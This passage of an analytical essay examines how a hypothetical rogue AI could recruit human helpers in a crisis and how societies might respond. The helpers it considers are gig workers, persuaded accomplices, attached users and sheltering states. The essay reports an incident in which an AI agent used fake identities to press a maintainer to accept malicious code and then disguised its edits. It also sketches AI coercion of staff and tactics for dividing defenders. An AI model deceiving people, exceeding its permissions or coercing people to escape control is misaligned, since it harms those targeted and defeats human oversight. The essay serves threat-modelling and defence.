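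Hardly anyone has tested these preparations against an AI attacker. The published runs of Smith and colleagues' exercise don't give players better-protected infrastructure or ready-made plans, though future runs may. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues heard proposals to simulate attacks on critical systems. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, complicated by signs of foreign interference and weak infrastructure. Such discussions can reveal that officials disagree about who has the authority to act, but they can't show whether hospital staff could find the paper forms they need.

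Engineers have carried out more realistic tests against human attackers. In November 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had crews try to restart a blacked-out test grid on Plum Island, New York, while a team of hackers kept attacking it. This was a harder test than the Iberian blackout, where nobody was trying to stop the engineers, and a rogue AI might interfere with repairs as the hackers did. But no patients or voters depended on the Plum Island grid. A country could learn more by having a few towns run their clinics, shops and water plants without the cloud for a weekend, after warning everyone. The trial would show which services failed first and how soon residents asked for them back.

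## People who would help the AI

A rogue AI can send messages and move money by itself, but it needs people to replace a failed chip, carry a hard disk across a border or open the door of a data centre. People might do these things for pay, out of fear, conviction or attachment, to gain an advantage over a rival, or without knowing whom they were helping. Such helpers would make the AI harder to beat, but they would also give the public someone to punish, because police can arrest them.

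### Errands for an unknown employer

The easiest people to recruit are probably those who never learn who is paying them. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes an AI agent that divides a crime into small jobs and hires people for them through freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. In the January scenario, one person might collect a parcel of chips and another might rent a storage unit with a good electricity supply, and neither would have to know about the other. The AI would need money and an account that passed the site's checks.

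AI agents can already hire people openly for physical tasks on RentAHuman, a website that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026. Krook quotes one listing for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man outside a club in Barcelona.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings from the site on 20 February. About a third were posted through software connections instead of the web page, though people may have been directing some of that software. The median offer was $25 per worker. Some listings were for help with fraud, such as opening accounts or posing as someone else. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one who used a software connection, so workers could not reliably tell whether an AI was hiring them.

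YeckehZaare (2026) took another snapshot on 31 May for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. Nearly half of the 779 genuine task listings required someone to act in the physical world. Only 72 had a label linking the poster to an agent or bot, and those came from 20 displayed names. Two rival sites were almost empty.

Many people wanted work on RentAHuman, which claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch, and Mehta and Deshkumar counted a median of 29 applications per listing. Getting paid was harder, and an Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). Of the 37 listings marked as completed in February, 35 showed no worker hired. The site is good evidence that people will apply to run errands for an unknown employer, but not that an AI could get much done there. An AI would probably do better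 with an ordinary courier company.

This kind of help reveals nothing about resolve. A driver can hate the AI and still deliver its parcels.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get help from a person who did not know what it was. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had set several models a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and with some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

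In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A volunteer maintainer normally has to approve each change. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but he refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

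AISI found no resulting harm, but it warned that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents. It also could not establish when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by the intended route.

A similar campaign by humans had already succeeded. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed helpful changes to XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the tool's tired volunteer maintainer was too slow, and he gradually gave Jia Tan more control. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a back door. An engineer at Microsoft found it in March after noticing that some logins took half a second too long.

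The AISI agent worked for only a few days, while Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust. The maintainer's refusal is therefore encouraging evidence about hasty deception, but much weaker evidence about an AI that starts preparing long before January.

### Persuading a donor and recruiting an accomplice

A sufficiently persuasive AI could also recruit people who know what it is. The best evidence on how persuasive AI is comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

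In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinions by about 8 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, compared with about 7 points for professional canvassers, 5 for randomly chosen people, and 13 or 14 for the AI models.

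The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with an AI or one of 18 professional fundraisers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

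When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from about 13 points to 2, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the original conversation.

Giving 21 pence to a children's charity is very different from helping an attacker that has killed several hundred of one's compatriots. The donor does something friends would approve of, pays almost nothing and can forget about it the same day. A data-centre technician who lets a rogue AI keep its servers risks prison and has to keep hiding what he did. If his doubts return after a week, he can go to the police. The experiments do not show that an AI could overcome these obstacles. However, an AI could talk to him every day, and nobody has tested the effect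 of months of conversation.

But the AI may need very few accomplices, whereas a fundraiser needs many donors. If it contacted ten million people and one in 100,000 agreed to help, it would have 100 helpers. One of them with access to a large data centre could help it more than a million sympathisers. The average effect of a conversation is a poor guide to how many such people exist.

People have given this kind of help for money in recent years. In March 2024 a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a small-time drug dealer, had organised the attack for Russia's Wagner Group after making contact through Telegram, and recruited others to carry it out. A court sentenced him to 17 years in prison in 2025. He knew whom he was working for but had never met them. A rogue AI with stolen cryptocurrency could pay people in much the same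 way.

### Attachment and conviction

Some people might help an AI because they are fond of it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite petitions and a "keep4o" campaign. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT has so many users that this could be several hundred thousand people. In August 2025, about 200 people attended a half-joking funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired.

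An AI could offer such people its continued company. In return, they might plead for it in public, pass on its messages, or keep a copy at home if the model was small enough. But the protesters were asking a company to keep providing a product, and no one had died. They were also attached to a particular model, so their attachment would help the January AI only if it was that model or could convincingly imitate it.

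One criminal case suggests that attachment to an AI can contribute to violence. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin and meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai replied that this was "very wise" and said he could do it. Police caught him with a crossbow at Windsor Castle (Krook incorrectly says Buckingham Palace). Krook reports that the judge considered the chatbot's encouragement part of the reason for the crime. But Chail was mentally ill, and Sarai encouraged a plan he brought to it rather than recruiting him.

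Other people might help the AI on principle, without being paid. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) quotes a talk by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, who expected AI to displace humanity and said that we should "embrace it and prepare for it". Sutton was describing a long-term succession and did not endorse an attack, but someone with similar views might refuse to help delete the AI, or might give it access to a server.

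### Control without territory

Research on civil wars suggests that sympathy matters less than these examples imply. In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of his book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2006) separates what people prefer from what they do. He cites an account of Vietnam in which a farmer might attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in the government's election the next morning, and both sides would count him as a supporter. People may also join a rebellion to save their lives, whatever they think of its aims. According to the summary of his thesis in *The Enduring Influence of The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2023), civilians collaborate more with an armed group when it controls more territory.

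For Kalyvas, a government controls an area when its troops and officials can move there safely day and night, and rebels control an area when they can keep the government out. People are more likely to collaborate with the group that controls their area because they expect it to find and punish anyone who helps the other side, and because they may have no alternative.

Even without patrols, a distributed AI might control things that a person depends on. Suppose the manager of a water plant reports a suspicious login to the FBI. The AI reads his email, empties his bank account and cancels his daughter's prescription, while a colleague who kept quiet loses nothing. The rest of the staff would learn not to report anything. The AI could also threaten to publish their secrets, or pay someone to throw a brick through a window.

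In the January scenario this control would be patchy. The AI has disabled payments and medical records, but the government still has police, courts and food supplies. On Kalyvas's account, the AI would find helpers mainly where it could affect people's livelihoods and the government could not protect them. Emergency cash and paper prescriptions might prevent more collaboration than appeals to patriotism. But his evidence comes from groups that could kill people in person and often stayed for years, and nobody knows whether freezing people's bank accounts would frighten them as much as the threat of being shot.

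People who help out of fear are also unreliable. Kalyvas notes that between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people to betrayal from within than to German action. Anyone who knowingly works for the AI can inform on it, and someone who helped only out of fear has a good reason to inform once the government can protect him.

### States that shelter the AI

A government might also help the AI, usually to gain an advantage over its rivals. The AI could offer new technology or stolen secrets, or promise not to attack the country's power grid. In return, the government could provide data centres and electricity, and keep its police from searching for the AI. It would not have to admit to helping, because bureaucratic delays could protect the AI almost as well as a treaty.

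No state is known to have sheltered a rogue AI, but several have found it useful to tolerate criminals who attack foreigners. Russia long left ransomware gangs mostly alone, and some gangs wrote their software to avoid computers set to Russian. Moscow also treated the gangs partly as a bargaining chip. In January 2022 the Russian security service arrested members of one gang, REvil, at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon ended.

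Sheltering an AI would be more dangerous than sheltering the gang. Russia could arrest the gang when it chose to, while a government that let an AI spread through its data centres might be unable to remove it later. A cautious government would see this, but one that was losing a war or feared collapse might take the risk.

If a state hosted the AI, the public in the attacked country would see it as much more like al-Qaeda in 2001, whose hosts had a capital that American aircraft could reach. The rally would probably grow. But the AI could still become harder to beat, because the host's army, and perhaps its nuclear weapons, would protect it.

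### Park and Tegmark's model of a divided defence

Park and Tegmark use a mathematical model to explain why people who face a common threat may fail to unite. The opponent in their model is a movement of people and companies that want AI to replace human workers, so applying the model to a rogue AI extends it beyond the case they studied.

The resisting side has m equal parts and its opponent has n. The opponent's total strength is s times that of the resisters. They fight a series of battles, and the resisters win each one with probability:

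p = 1 / (1 + sm/n)

Splitting up makes each part weaker, so p falls as m rises. The resisters win the whole conflict once they have won n more battles than they have lost, and they lose it once they have lost m more than they have won. If x stands for sm/n and is not exactly 1, their overall chance is:

q = (1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ)

If the opponent is four times as strong but has ten parts, the resisters have a 60% chance of winning when united, 39% when split into two groups, and about 8% when split into three.

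Uniting costs each member an amount c. Victory brings the member a benefit b in every later period, and r measures how heavily the member discounts the future. If unity raises the chance of winning from q₀ to q₁, a member refuses to unite when:

(b/c) × (q₁ − q₀) / (eʳ − 1) < 1

In the example, joining the two halves raises the chance of victory by 21 percentage points. A member to whom victory is worth 100 in total should therefore be willing to give up as much as 21 for unity. Someone who thinks the opponent is invincible, or too weak to matter, sees no gain in uniting and gives up nothing. Members who are short-sighted or underestimate how much they would lose in a defeat undervalue victory. A "collaborationist", in Park and Tegmark's sense, expects to be worse off if his own side wins, so his b is negative and he refuses to unite even if it requires no sacrifice.

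An AI could therefore divide its opponents without making anyone like it. It could tell some people that resistance was hopeless and others that the danger was exaggerated, and both groups would stop contributing. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that it could argue either case well.

The model makes the strong assumptions that members do whatever benefits them most, that the opponent is powerful enough for unity always to help, and that any single member can veto united action. One collaborationist is so destructive in the model because of this veto. An individual who helps an AI has nothing like that power, because engineers can delete copies of the AI without asking every citizen. The veto assumption fits states somewhat better, since each can refuse to search its own data centres, but the others can still go ahead without it. Park and Tegmark support the model with cases such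 as Napoleon's defeat of divided armies in Italy in 1796–97, which illustrate the danger of division but do not test the formula.

### Suspicion

Even a few collaborators could make people distrust one another, because nobody would know who the collaborators were. Telling friends from enemies is also difficult in civil wars, and Kalyvas calls this the identification problem. In a large country, even an accurate test for collaborators may not solve it.

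Suppose 1,000 of America's roughly 260 million adults knowingly help the AI, and investigators screen everyone's messages and payments with a method that detects 90% of helpers and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 900 helpers and about 260,000 innocent people, so fewer than one suspect in 250 would be guilty. These figures are invented, but any search for a rare kind of offender has the same problem.

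The AI could easily make this worse. It could send money to the account of a mayor who opposed it, then leak the bank records. It could also hire thousands of people to run pointless errands, so that investigators wasted weeks on couriers who had delivered nothing important.

Fear of traitors has sometimes done more damage than the traitors. Kalyvas describes how communist rebels in the Philippines killed hundreds of their own members and supporters between 1986 and 1988 because they feared informers. In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist in California, of communist sympathies. They held him under partial house arrest for years, then let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the country's missile programme. After an AI attack, suspicion would fall heavily on engineers who had worked with the system, though the government would need their help to fight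 it.

### An enemy whom police can arrest

Collaborators could also strengthen the rally by giving people an enemy they can identify and punish. In June 1942 German submarines landed eight saboteurs on the American coast. The FBI caught them within two weeks, the press celebrated, and the government executed six of them in August. Americans had little chance of punishing Hitler himself that summer, but they could see that his agents had failed. The country was already united, so nobody can say how much the executions added to its resolve.

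Arresting collaborators would also hinder the AI, since a technician or money launderer in prison can't replace its chips or pay its rent. Most displaced blame would not have this effect. People who knowingly help the AI are therefore better targets than a rival state that had nothing to do with the attack, or an engineer who once worked for the developer.

The same war shows how easily the search for traitors turns into persecution. In 1942 the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes on the West Coast into camps. About two-thirds of them were American citizens. In a national poll that March, 93% approved of moving Japanese people who were not citizens, and 59% approved of moving those who were. A federal commission later found no documented case of espionage or sabotage by Japanese Americans on the West Coast.

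Persecution on that scale did not weaken the country's resolve to fight Japan, so the third answer is wrong if it implies that turning on innocent people must weaken the war effort. But the injustice did little military harm because the United States was building an enormous army and the people in the camps were a small part of its workforce. A defence against an AI would depend far more on a few thousand specialists and on tips from the public.

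A few well-proven cases would probably help keep people united, at least for a while. Thousands of weak accusations would divide them, and many such accusations would arise because the AI hires people under false pretences. Krook expects a hired worker's criminal liability to depend on what the worker knew, but also proposes strict liability, which means guilt without proof of intent, where the risks of such work are common knowledge. That might discourage people from taking strange errands before an attack, but afterwards it could keep the government's best informers from coming forward.

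George Dasch, one of the eight saboteurs of 1942, turned himself in and told the FBI where to find the others. The government hid his role from the public. A military commission sentenced all eight men to death, but Franklin Roosevelt reduced Dasch's sentence to 30 years in prison. A courier who realises in the third week of January that he has been delivering chips to a rogue AI may know an address that engineers have been trying to find for days. He is more likely to share it if the government has promised not to prosecute him and his neighbours are not attacking couriers.
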